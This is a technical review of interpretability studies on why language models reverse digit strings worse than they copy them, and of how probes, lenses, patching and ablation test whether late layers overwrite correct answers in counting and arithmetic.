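Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model with absolute positional encodings to find out whether more training closes the gap. They used 50,000 training examples for each copying task, then tested the model on sequences up to twice as long. The data with repeated tokens included digit strings, such as 9975813713 and its reversal 3173185799, with one token per digit.

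After fine-tuning, the difference between the two directions largely disappeared. In both directions, accuracy on the longer strings was perfect when no token occurred twice but dropped when tokens were repeated. These models had learned their training data completely, so the errors came from the longer strings.

Veitsman and colleagues then looked at the attention heads, using short strings of lowercase letters without repeats. Training on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads, which had been weaker than the induction heads, and training on forward copying strengthened the induction heads. To test whether the model used these heads, they cut the path that carries a token's predecessor to the answer, in all heads at once. In pretrained models, this severely impaired reversal and left copying intact, while cutting the induction path impaired copying and left reversal intact.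 In fine-tuned models, accuracy on the affected task fell to zero.

This causal evidence is much stronger than a picture of where a head attends. It shows that pretrained models use anti-induction for strings of up to about ten different letters. It doesn't show what they do with a 50-digit number, where each digit occurs five times on average, so matching a single digit can't be enough. Llama 3.1 70B reversed most of the 15-digit lists in the digit-span tests, which must contain repeats, so the model must either match a longer context or make some use of positions.

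### Adding backward text to training

If models are bad at reversal because they rarely see text repeated backwards, adding such text to their training should help. Sabry and Belz (2025) tried this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* with RoPE models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They placed short snippets before some of the ordinary training texts. Each snippet contained 20 random tokens, a separator, and the same 20 tokens again, in the same order or reversed. At the start of training, half of the texts had a snippet before them, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Some models got only forward snippets, some only backward ones, and some a mixture. Models of the same size, including a control group without snippets, all used the same amount of computation.

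Sabry and Belz scored each head from 0 to 1 by how much of its attention went to the position an induction or anti-induction head would attend to. Induction scores came close to 1 in the two smaller sizes. Anti-induction scores stayed near zero at every size, and backward snippets made no real difference. The highest anti-induction score, about 0.04, was in a 0.5-billion-parameter model whose training snippets were all forward. The highest among the 1-billion-parameter models, about 0.02, was in the control group.

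That result is inconclusive, although it seems to count against the idea that backward text is simply too rare. Sabry and Belz scored the heads on 500 random tokens repeated in the same order, so they never observed the heads during a reversal. They also didn't report how well the models reversed anything. The snippets disappeared towards the end of training, so a skill learned early may have faded.

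The fixed length of the snippets may also matter. With one separator token, the distances for a reversed snippet are always 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 39. A model could learn these 20 distances and reverse every snippet by position, without an anti-induction head. It would score near zero on this test but still be good at reversing 20 tokens. A better experiment would vary the length of the snippets and test the models on reversal itself.

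### Why reversing is harder than copying

The three main possible causes of the gap are that backward text is rare in training, that tokens with several digits hide the digits that reversal has to rearrange, and that positions are harder to track. Several of the experiments remove one of these factors and leave the others in place.

| Experiment | What it removes | Is reversal still harder? |
|---|---|---|
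| One token per character (de Langis and colleagues; Veitsman and colleagues) | Digits hidden inside tokens | Yes |
| Finding one neighbour (Veitsman and colleagues) | Tracking positions over many steps | Yes, the token before is harder to find |
| Shared position numbers (*Position Coupling*) | Working out positions | No, both tasks are nearly perfect |
| Fine-tuning in both directions (Veitsman and colleagues) | Lack of practice | Hardly |

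The digit-span lists already ruled out hidden digits as the main cause, and the spaced characters that Veitsman and colleagues used confirm this.

The role of position tracking is harder to judge. It can't be the whole explanation, because pretrained models are worse at finding the token before a query than the token after, even though finding the token before takes one step and no counting. The small models in *Position Coupling* don't show a gap for tracking to explain either, since they failed at both tasks without shared position numbers. Pretrained models, however, have had plenty of practice in matching contexts forwards, so they can do most copying without tracking positions. In reversal, matching is weaker and repeated digits make it fail sooner, so the model probably has to rely on positions more often. Tracking could then contribute to the gap even if it is equally hard in both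 directions.

Lack of practice is the best-supported explanation. Fine-tuning on a few tens of thousands of examples nearly closed the gap without changing the model's architecture, so the architecture can't have caused it. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports a similar result for the reversal curse, though this is only an analogy: accuracy on facts learned in training became nearly equal in both directions once the training text contained both orders. Ordinary text often repeats names, phrases and quotations in their original order but rarely reverses them. Veitsman and colleagues suggest that models develop fewer and weaker anti-induction heads for this reason, but they didn't examine the pretraining data, and they fine-tuned only one fairly old model. Fine-tuning also gives a model practice at everything reversal involves, including tracking positions,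 so by itself it can't show which skill was missing.

*Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that the usual training objective, predicting the next token, has no preferred direction, so any preference must come from the data or from other training signals. The proof compares a model that reads text forwards with its mirror image, which reads reversed text with the attention mask reversed too. This has little bearing on copying and reversal, so it adds little support for the conclusion above. If a text contains 582 twice, the reversed text contains 285 twice, which is still a repetition in the same order. Reversing the whole training set would therefore give a model no additional practice in reversing numbers, which requires text in which 582 is followed by 285.

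No published work appears to have traced how a large pretrained model reverses a long number. The circuit experiments used short strings of different letters, and the digit-span studies scored only the answers. The method Veitsman and colleagues used to study errors in forward copying would also suit reversal. They had models copy paragraphs of about 500 tokens of scrambled pseudo-Latin with many repeated words, then aligned each copy with its source to find where errors began. Nearly all of them began right after a token that had more than one possible successor in the source, as context matching predicts. If models reverse numbers by anti-induction, errors should begin after a digit with more than one possible predecessor, and the answer should skip or repeat exactly the digits between two occurrences of that digit. Errors that begin after digits with only one predecessor, or that become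 more common as $k$ grows regardless of the digits, would suggest position tracking instead.

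## How researchers look for an answer inside a model

When a model reverses 47279 as 974 instead of 97274, the output suggests that the model skipped from one 7 to the other, which would drop exactly the missing 2 and 7. Most errors are less informative. A model that copies 58213964 as 58273964 may never have found the 1, or it may have found it and still written a 7. To distinguish these cases, researchers read the vectors inside the model, or change them and see how the output changes.

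Their results can support three claims about the lost 1, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Readable: the vectors contain the right value | Apply a probe or a lens | The right value comes out much more often than in control tests |
| Used: the output depends on that value | Swap it for another value | The output changes to match |
| Repairable: something interferes with the value | Remove the suspected part when the output is wrong | The output becomes right |

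To show that a later layer overwrote the 1, researchers need evidence that the error can be repaired. Being able to read the 1 inside the model isn't enough, because it may never have influenced the output.

### Linear probes

A linear probe takes in the vector at one token position and layer and returns a guess at some value, such as a digit. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, trained a separate probe for every position, layer and variable in short arithmetic problems. Each probe learned from 10,000 problems and faced 2,000 new ones. Its guess is

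$$\hat v = \underset{s \in \{0,\ldots,9\}}{\arg\max}\; (W h_{t,\ell} + b)_s$$

where $h_{t,\ell}$ is the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $W$ and $b$ are learned. Training adjusts only the probe and leaves the model unchanged. If the probe does much better than guessing on new problems, a simple rule can extract the value from the vector.

That rule may do some of the work itself. Suppose a vector contains two digits $x$ and $y$ as quantities, and the model has not added them. A linear probe can give each candidate $s$ the score

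$$s(x+y) - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(s-(x+y)\bigr)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x+y)^2.$$

The left side is linear in $x$ and $y$, so the probe can compute it, and the right side is largest when $s = x + y$. The probe therefore outputs the correct sum, even though the model never computed it.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens needs no training. It takes a vector from the middle of the model and applies the final output step to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

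$$\operatorname{lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}\bigl(W_U \operatorname{norm}(h_\ell)\bigr)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the final vector into logits, and $\operatorname{norm}$ is the usual rescaling. The result ranks all tokens by the logit the vector already gives them.

Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, 2025) used this lens on Llama 3.2 3B with expressions such as 2 + 3 × 3, where the model has to get 9 before 11. They created 8,547 expressions from single-digit numbers and kept the 4,401 that the model answered correctly. In 2,799 of these (64%), the intermediate result was the lens's top token at some layer between 16 and 27. It always reached the top after an MLP block, not after attention.

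This is good evidence that intermediate results are often readable, but the 64% is hard to interpret precisely. The rules for creating expressions allow (3 + 4) × 1, where the intermediate result is also the answer, and 5 + 3 × 1, where it is a number from the prompt. The model also answered every expression correctly, so the figure doesn't show whether the intermediate result is missing when the answer is wrong. A linear probe could read the intermediate result right after the first layer, long before it appeared in the lens, but the probe may have been combining the numbers itself.

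The logit lens assumes that a middle layer represents tokens in the same way as the last layer, which becomes less true the further back the layer is. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the *Jacobian lens*. They measure how a small change to a vector at layer $\ell$ changes the final vectors at the same and later positions, and average over 1,000 texts:

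$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \operatorname{lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}\bigl(W_U \operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The Jacobian lens ranks tokens by how strongly a vector tends to make the model write them, now or later. In Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found known intermediate concepts more reliably than the logit lens on all six kinds of prompt tested. When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens's top-ranked token was 21, then 42 at later layers, and 49 only in the last few layers.

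In another of their examples, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while computing 3² − 2 without writing it down. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine", then "seven", and in the final layers "edly", the next piece of the sentence. The "seven" disappeared before the output, but this was not an error. A token that ranks highest in the middle layers but not at the end is therefore not enough to show overwriting, because it may belong to a different task.

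### Patching and ablation

To find out whether a model uses a value, researchers have to intervene in its computation. In *activation patching*, they run the model on two prompts, say one with 58213964 and one with 58273964, and save the vectors from the second run. They then rerun the first prompt, replacing one or more of its vectors with the saved ones. If the model now writes a 7 where it wrote a 1 before, the replaced vectors carry information that the output depends on.

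Replacing a whole vector changes every quantity it encodes, so the result doesn't identify which one mattered. A narrower method replaces only the part of the vector that encodes one value. Levy and Geva did this by editing single digits inside Llama 3 8B. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the directions that their lens assigns to two tokens. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" while the model computed the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

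When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country for another, the answer changed as intended in 42 of 48 trials, but swapping one number word for another at the same strength never worked. They suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the part of its vectors that the lens covers, or may represent them in directions that don't match the number tokens. Either way, a lens that works well for countries may miss a lot of what happens to digits.

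*Ablation* removes a part of the computation instead of replacing it. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues set the output of attention to zero, one layer at a time. Llama 3.2 3B got 95.7% of the previously correct answers wrong without the first layer's attention, and 42.2% without the second layer's. This shows that early attention is necessary, but not that the model uses the intermediate result, since without attention it may not connect the numbers with the operators. Ablation can also put a model into a state that never occurs in normal use, so some of the errors may come from that unusual state rather than from the loss of the removed part.

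For a digit error, the most useful quantity to follow is the *logit difference* between the right and the wrong digit:

$$\Delta_\ell = (w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{wrong}})^\top \operatorname{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Here $w_{\text{right}}$ and $w_{\text{wrong}}$ are the rows of $W_U$ for the two digits. After the last layer, a positive difference means the right digit is more likely than the wrong one. At earlier layers, the sign of the difference shows which digit ranks higher under the logit lens. Since the residual stream is a sum, the final difference is also a sum of contributions from the modules, if the rescaling is held fixed.

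Suppose the final logit is 10 for the correct digit "1" and 12 for "7", a difference of −2. If a late attention head contributed 1 to the logit of "1" and 4 to that of "7", it lowered the difference by 3. Removing the head should therefore raise the difference to +1, giving "1" the higher logit. This prediction may be wrong, because later layers also receive the head's output and may behave differently without it. Researchers have to remove the head and run the model again to see whether it outputs "1".

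Researchers who remove a part of the model they suspect of causing errors need controls. If they test only wrong outputs, accuracy starts at zero, so any change to the output can only raise it. Removing that part has to correct more errors than removing a random part of the same size, and it shouldn't spoil outputs that were already right. Most tests of this kind concern counting and arithmetic.

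### Readable values that the output doesn't use

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, show how far apart readable and used can be. They trained three small ten-layer transformers to find a digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The digit's place $D$ counts from the right, starting at 0, so the answer is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

In base 10, the task is to pick out a digit by its place from the right, which a model also has to do when it reverses a number by position. For $N = 582$ and $D = 1$, the answer is 8. The obvious way to compute the formula is to calculate $B^D$, divide $N$ by it, round down and take the remainder.

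The models answered 99.83% of new combinations of number and base correctly, and probes seemed to confirm these steps. At the token for $D$, a linear probe predicted $B^D$ almost perfectly after the first layer ($R^2 = 1.00$, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the quotient $N/B^D$ nearly as well two layers later ($R^2 = 0.96$). A regression on the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached an $R^2$ of only 0.25 and 0.50 for the same two quantities. These results do not establish that the models divide in the way the formula suggests.

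Darade and Thorat then tested what information the output positions get from the $D$ token. At every layer, they replaced the keys and values that those positions receive from the token with those from a second prompt, which differed in only one of the three inputs.

| Input that differs in the second prompt | Original answer | Second prompt's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
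| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

If the output used the quotient stored at this token, a different $N$ or $B$ there would have changed the answer too. The output takes only $D$ from this token and gets $N$ and $B$ by other routes. It still depends heavily on the token, since blocking its attention to the token at every layer cut accuracy to 32%. Some of the same quantities were nearly as readable in untrained networks with random weights as in the trained models, which adds to the doubt about the probes.

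Darade and Thorat accept that the model may still use the step-by-step method, dividing at the output positions, where all three inputs meet. They claim only that the output does not use the quotient at the $D$ token. They suggest that this quotient may be a by-product. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a calculation that is useful at one position may also run at another.

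Larger models also contain unused values. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026), Qwen2.5 7B had to name the capital of the country where a given city lies, without naming the country. From layer 12 onwards, a simple readout identified the country at the last token of the prompt in at least 92% of cases. Replacing the entire vector at that token, at layers up to 20, had no effect on the answer, so the model was not using the country's value from there. The country was also readable at the city's own token, and the model did use it there, since replacing only the part of the vector that encodes the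 country changed the capital it named in 79% of cases.

### Copied digits that probes miss

Low probe accuracy can be misleading too. Shalev Merin tested Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B and two versions of Ouro, a model that runs its layers several times, on 137 sets of ten word problems. The problems in each set differed only in the last digit of one number. All four models have single-digit tokens. An ordinary probe trained on other questions and applied at the end of the prompt got the digit right in 12% to 27% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. Training on about 45,000 questions raised accuracy to at most 52%.

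The digit was still present in the vectors. To detect it, Shalev Merin subtracted the average vector of each set of ten versions of a question, which left only the differences that the changed digit caused. A probe trained on these differences got the digit right 79% to 88% of the time on average in three of the models, and at least 92% in the fourth. The method needs all ten versions, so it can show that a digit is present but can't read it from a single new prompt. Ordinary probes do much better when the prompts differ only in their numbers. For plain additions, they read both numbers with 96% to 100% accuracy, so they would probably work on copying prompts with fixed wording too.

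Irrelevant words, including a colour, also left traces at the end of the prompt. A probe that appears to find a sum there may therefore be reading the two numbers and adding them, as in the formula for linear probes above. Similarly, when a model copying 58213964 is about to write the 3, the vector may contain traces of all eight digits. A probe trained to read the fifth digit could then find the 3 even if attention had mostly fetched the 9.

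Shalev Merin proposes several checks for values that a model has supposedly computed. One is to train the same probe on the input digits alone and count only accuracy above that baseline. Another is to change a plus to a minus, after which the vectors should fit the difference better than the sum. A third, to test whether the model uses the value, is to remove any directions that encode copied digits and then swap the part that encodes the value.

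### The re-test of Kudo and colleagues

Kudo and colleagues studied problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", which the model solves by writing out the steps (a *chain of thought*). They concluded that models work out B and A while writing the steps, not while reading the problem. They counted a value as available only if a probe identified it with more than 90% accuracy. In Qwen2.5 7B, the best probe before the steps got B right 50.5% of the time and A 17.9%, but during the steps both were above 97%. They found the same order of events in nine models.

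When Shalev Merin repeated the test on Qwen2.5 7B, a probe read B correctly 64% of the time before the model wrote the steps. In a version with shorter steps, swapping parts of the vector at the end of B's equation showed that the model mostly used the copied digit from this position, rather than an early value of B. The copied digit is one of the inputs for computing B. Replacing only that digit changed the model's later B in 96% of cases, as often as replacing the whole vector. Replacing the part that encodes B, without the copied digit, changed it in 2%. Shalev Merin still considers it an open question whether the model also holds B itself before it writes the steps.

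The evidence is clearer when the model answers without steps. Shalev Merin used pairs of problems with the same answer but different values of B, and replaced the vectors at all five tokens between B's equation and the final space before the answer, at every layer. If these tokens carried B, the model should have added it to the other number and given a new, predictable answer. It did so in 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, compared with 88% to 90% when the replaced token was one of the numbers being added. A probe could still read B at the last token of the prompt up to 58% of the time, although the model used nothing from that token to produce its answer.

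So the re-test casts doubt on the probes but, for direct answers, supports Kudo and colleagues' conclusion. But when the two problems had different answers, the replacement produced the second problem's answer in about 8% of cases, so there may still be a weak early trace of the answer, or of what is needed to compute it.

Besides using probes, Kudo and colleagues replaced the model's vectors one equation at a time. In Qwen2.5 7B, replacing the vectors for B's equation in the problem had almost no effect on the B in the written steps. Replacing them where the model had repeated the equation in the steps did have an effect. They tested nine models and five levels of difficulty, while the re-test covers one model and one level. They acknowledge that the vectors they replaced contain mixed information.

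These are good answers, although the low probe scores before the steps are still weak evidence that B was absent. The patching is stronger evidence, but it covered only one equation and four layers at a time, so a value stored in several places could have survived it. The first version of Shalev Merin's plus-to-minus test failed on a value the model was certainly computing, and its replacement also responded to unused values in small trained models. The whole-vector replacements don't depend on that test and are the most convincing part of the study.

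Kudo and colleagues also looked at problems where Llama 3.2 3B wrote the wrong value for B. Their probe had often read the right value earlier in the output. This could be overwriting, but so far the finding shows only that the right value was readable. Kudo and colleagues say the cause of these mistakes is unclear.

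## Right answers that later layers replace

Suppose a model is copying 58213964 and has written 582. After layer 20, the correct next digit, 1, leads 7 by 1.5 logits. If an MLP block in a later layer raises 7 by 2 logits more than 1, the model writes 58273964. The 1 may still be readable in the final vector even though the model wrote 7.

Three studies come close to testing this. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) had models count the letters in a word. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) had them count repeated words. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had them add three-digit numbers. All three tasks require the model to compute the answer instead of taking it from the prompt.

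| Task | Readable | Used | Repairable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | Yes at the word, less so where the model answers | Not tested on wrong answers | Not tested |
| Counting repeated words | Perhaps, but the probe may read the prompt's length | Not tested | At some lengths, in one of two models |
| Adding | Yes, at least in part | Not tested | Not tested inside the model |

### Counting letters

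Datta and colleagues gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most likely next token as the answer. Across the 10,000 prompts, the right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often. All six base models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, scored close to the 33% that random guessing would give. The Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models answered 1 for almost every word. Llama 3.2 3B gave each answer about equally often, whatever the word was.

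The researchers then trained linear probes to read how often a given letter occurs in a word, and tested them on words not in the training set. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80% accurate at most layers in every model. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy in Qwen2.5 3B stayed below 80%. Datta and colleagues report that the probes could read the count whether or not the model answered correctly.

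That doesn't prove that the models had counted. If the vector for a word holds a separate trace of each "i", a linear probe can add up the traces itself, just as it can add two digits. Testing on new words rules out memorised answers, but the probe could still be doing the counting. The lower accuracy at the end of the prompt also suggests that some errors may occur simply because attention brings only part of the information to the position where the model answers.

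To find out where the right answer loses, they applied the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers per model and followed the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{model's answer}) - P(\text{right answer})$$

from layer to layer. In Qwen2.5 3B, the gap grew by 4 percentage points in the second-to-last MLP block, 9 in the last layer's attention and 8 in its MLP block. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the late growth, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP block. Datta and colleagues conclude that these parts suppress a right answer that the model has already encoded.

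However, the gap would grow even if the model had never favoured the right answer. It has to be positive after the last layer, because the sample contains only wrong answers. It probably starts near zero, because the lens gives digits little probability in earlier layers. When Venkatesh applied the lens to the chat versions of the same two models, no number was the top prediction in the first three quarters of the layers. So the gap has to grow near the end. Right answers can't serve as a control, because the two probabilities are then the same and the gap is always zero. The measurement shows where the wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one. To show that the wrong answer replaced the right one, we would also need to see the right count rank above it at an earlier layer.

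Datta and colleagues also used activation patching. They took pairs of prompts, such as counting the "a"s in "apple" and in "ada", and copied vectors from the first (clean) run into the second. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the clean prompt's right answer minus the average logit of its main rivals. Its value is $\Delta_1$ in the clean run, $\Delta_2$ in the second run, and $\Delta'$ in the second run after the patch. The effect of the patch is then

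$$r = \frac{\Delta' - \Delta_2}{\Delta_1 - \Delta_2}.$$

A value of 1 means the patch fully restores the preference for the clean prompt's answer, and a negative value means it weakens that preference. No single attention layer had a strong effect, so the information seems to travel through many heads. One late head in Qwen2.5 3B had an effect of about −10% to −15%, which Datta and colleagues take as further evidence of suppression.

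This is weak support. Datta and colleagues used only pairs in which the model already favoured the right count on the clean prompt, so the patching provides little evidence about wrong answers. Their averages also weight each score by its own size, which makes rare effects look common. Nine scores of zero and one of −0.1 would average −0.1 instead of the ordinary −0.01. The head's location is uncertain too. They place it in layer 32 and call this the final layer, but according to Venkatesh the model has 36 layers.

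The larger models and the chat versions showed the same growth of wrong answers in the late layers. Most of the chat versions alternated between 1 and 2 and were about 40% accurate. Nobody removed the suspected parts to see whether the right counts came out, so the study provides good evidence that late layers produce default answers, but much weaker evidence that they override a finished count.

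### Does the probe read a count or a length?

Venkatesh asked five chat models how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten apples separated by spaces. Qwen2.5 3B and 7B answered 10. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. Each model gave the same answer in ten runs, but the repeats add no evidence because the program always picked the most likely token.

Venkatesh then trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the number of apples from the vector at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probes' $R^2$ was above 0.99 from the first layer on, including the layers where the wrong answer replaced the right one. Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count correctly but a later block keeps the count from reaching the output.

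The probe may have detected the length of the prompt rather than the number of apples. Its data consisted of 13 prompts with the same wording and 3 to 15 apples, so each extra apple made the prompt one token longer. A probe that detected only length would have scored just as well.

The score before the first layer, −0.17, fits both interpretations. All 13 prompts end in the same token, so at that stage the probe has nothing to distinguish them. Venkatesh tested it on one prompt at a time after training it on the other twelve, and the best it can do without information is to guess their average. This gives

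$$R^2 = 1 - \left(\tfrac{13}{12}\right)^2 \approx -0.17.$$

After the first layer, attention has mixed the list into the last token's vector, and a list with more apples can give them a larger share of the mixture. The vectors of Llama 3.2 1B have about 2,000 entries, so a linear probe can easily fit 13 points if the vectors change steadily with length. Language models do contain information about length that a probe can read. *How Much is Left?* (2026) found that a linear probe on Qwen3 4B could estimate how many tokens of its answer the model still had to write, though the average error was around 80 tokens in the upper layers.

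Two of Venkatesh's other results are also evidence against the idea that the probe measures the count used for the output. At the final layer, $R^2$ was 0.93 in Llama 3.2 3B, which got the answer wrong, but only 0.86 and 0.84 in the two Qwen models that got it right. When the fifth or sixth word in the list of ten was a banana, Qwen2.5 3B still answered 10, which is the length of the list, not the number of apples. A better test would use lists of equal length with different numbers of apples, and put varying amounts of unrelated text before them.

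### The layer table for repeated words

The logit lens gives more direct evidence. Venkatesh recorded which whole number from 1 to 19 had the highest logit at the start of each layer, after its attention block, and after its MLP block. Here are the decisive layers for ten apples.

| Model | Layer | On entry | After attention | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 12 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
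| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26 | 10 | 10 | 14 |

In the 3B model, the right answer, 10, ranks first after layer 24 and throughout layer 25. The MLP block in layer 26, about 93% of the way through the model, then returns 14 to first place. This is the pattern expected from overwriting. In the 1B model, however, layer 14, at 87.5% of depth, replaces one wrong answer, 12, with another, 8. The right answer, 10, is among the top five tokens from layer 14 on, but never ranks first in the layers shown.

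Qwen2.5 1.5B settles on 8 in layer 24, 86% of the way through the model. Its tokens are single digits, so it writes 10 as a 1 followed by a 0, and the lens can't track 10 as a single candidate. Venkatesh notes that the right answer therefore isn't directly visible in that model.

The case for overwriting in the 3B model gets weaker when the number of apples changes.

| Apples | Leading on entry to layer 26 | Leading after its MLP |
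|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 11 | 10 | 14 |
| 12 | 10 | 14 |

The value on entry is right only for ten apples. It is still 10 for eleven and twelve, so it looks more like a rough estimate than a count. For seven apples, the same block replaces a wrong 6 with the right 7. In the 1B model, 12 leads on entry to layer 14 for every length tested, including seven and fifteen apples, so that value can't be a count.

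Late MLP blocks also produce correct answers. When the 1B model had to count ten different words in a list, the MLP block in layer 16 made the correct answer, 10, the top prediction. An answer that appears in the last few layers is therefore not a sign of a fault.

### Removing the suspected block

Venkatesh also removed the two blocks by setting their output to zero. In the 3B model, a second version of the test replaced the block's output with its average on lists of different words. These are the resulting answers.

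| Apples | 1B, unchanged | 1B, layer 14 at zero | 3B, layer 26 at zero | 3B, layer 26 averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

Removing the block from the 1B model corrected none of the wrong answers and made the one right answer wrong. The block does affect the output, since removing it changed the answers for twelve and fifteen apples from 8 to 16, but it was not replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

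The 3B model gives better evidence. Both interventions moved the logit difference towards the right answer by 1.5 to 5.9 logits at every length, so the block does favour wrong answers on these lists. With the averaged output, the model was right for 8, 9 and 11 apples but wrong for 10, the only case where the lens had shown the right answer leading just before. Setting the output to zero left the answer for 10 apples at 14, possibly because layer 22 had also written a 14 into the stream, or because of the layers after 26.

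The right answer for eleven apples may be partly luck. The 3B model answers 11 when it counts ten different words, so an average taken from such lists may push the answer towards 11. Venkatesh also doesn't report comparing this result with removing another block of the same size.

What the block does also depends on the layout of the list. With spaces between the apples, it raised 14 over 10 by 1.75 logits. With commas, line breaks or vertical bars, it favoured 10 by 2.1 to 4.1 logits, and the model answered correctly. None of these separators helped the 1B model. (For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the paper says in one place that commas fix the answer and in another that they don't.)

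The wording of the question also affected the answer. Two of the five wordings Venkatesh tried on the 3B model gave the right answer, 10. For one of them, the lens still showed 8 after layer 26, so the last two layers must have replaced this wrong answer with the right one.

### Adding three-digit numbers

Sun and colleagues studied the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which splits numbers into single-digit tokens. They gave it sums such as 327 + 471, all with answers below 1,000, and used probes to read its vectors at the equals sign, just before it writes the first digit of the answer. The probes read only the hundreds digit, where most of the model's errors occur.

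The data were 800 sums, half of which the model got wrong, with 30% set aside for testing. In the last layers, a probe for the digit the model was about to write reached about 92% accuracy, and a separate probe for the correct digit reached more than 90%. Even if all the second probe's mistakes fell on sums the model got wrong, the probe must have identified the correct digit in roughly 80% of them. Including so many wrong answers makes this a much better test than an average over mostly right ones.

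A probe that fitted the digit to a straight line did badly, while one that placed the ten digits around a circle did about as well as a small neural network. This agrees with Levy and Geva, who also found digits arranged in circles.

Sun and colleagues asked whether the probes might be doing the addition. They found that a small neural network could read each digit of the two input numbers at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy, but that the correct sum became readable only much later. If the probes were adding the inputs, they should have succeeded at layer 5, so they probably didn't do all of the addition, though they may have done some of it. In 327 + 471, for example, the hundreds digits add up to 7, and the answer begins with 7 rather than 8 because 27 + 71 is 98, which is too small to carry. A late layer may contain the 7 and an uncertain signal about the carry, which a trained probe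 could combine more reliably than the model does. Sun and colleagues favour a similar interpretation, in which the probes refine partial, noisy information about the sum.

The researchers then built detectors that predict whether the model's answer is wrong. Some used two probes, one to read the digit the model was about to write and one to read the correct digit, and compared the results. Another classified the vector directly. Most were more than 90% accurate, and the best came close to 95%, against 50% for guessing. The direct classifier could work without finding the right answer, by learning to recognise sums that are hard for the model, such as those that narrowly miss a carry.

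Detectors trained on these plain sums were also about 85% accurate on word problems in which the model wrote out its additions step by step. When a detector flagged a step, Sun and colleagues had the model redo it after a short message such as "That step looks suspicious." With the best messages, the model corrected about 21 of 178 flagged errors (11.8%) and left all 22 wrongly flagged steps intact.

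In these repairs, the model computed the sum again from the start, so they don't show that it recovered a value it already had. The experiments read the vectors but didn't change them, so they don't show which layer led to the wrong digit or whether removing that layer would help. Sun and colleagues give better evidence than the two counting studies that a right answer can be partly readable when the output is wrong, but it is less clear whether the model ever favoured that answer.

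### How a late layer could favour the wrong answer

An MLP block can store a habit. In the formula $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, each row of $W_1$ responds to some pattern in the vector $h$, and when the pattern is present, the block adds the matching column of $W_2$. If the pattern amounts to "a question about a count" and the column favours the token 1, the model has a *learned default*. Let $m$ be the right answer's lead before this block, and $c$ the block's push towards the wrong answer. The wrong answer wins if

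$$c > m.$$

With a learned default, $c$ is about the same for every word, so a right answer reaches the output only if the earlier layers support it strongly. The Qwen models that answered 1 for nearly every word fit this description. Such a default can be useful in training because most letters that occur in a word occur only once, which makes 1 a sensible guess for a model that can't count reliably. A default in copying would produce the same wrong digit in copies of many different numbers, and the digit wouldn't have to occur in the source. The 7 in 58273964 could come from such a default.

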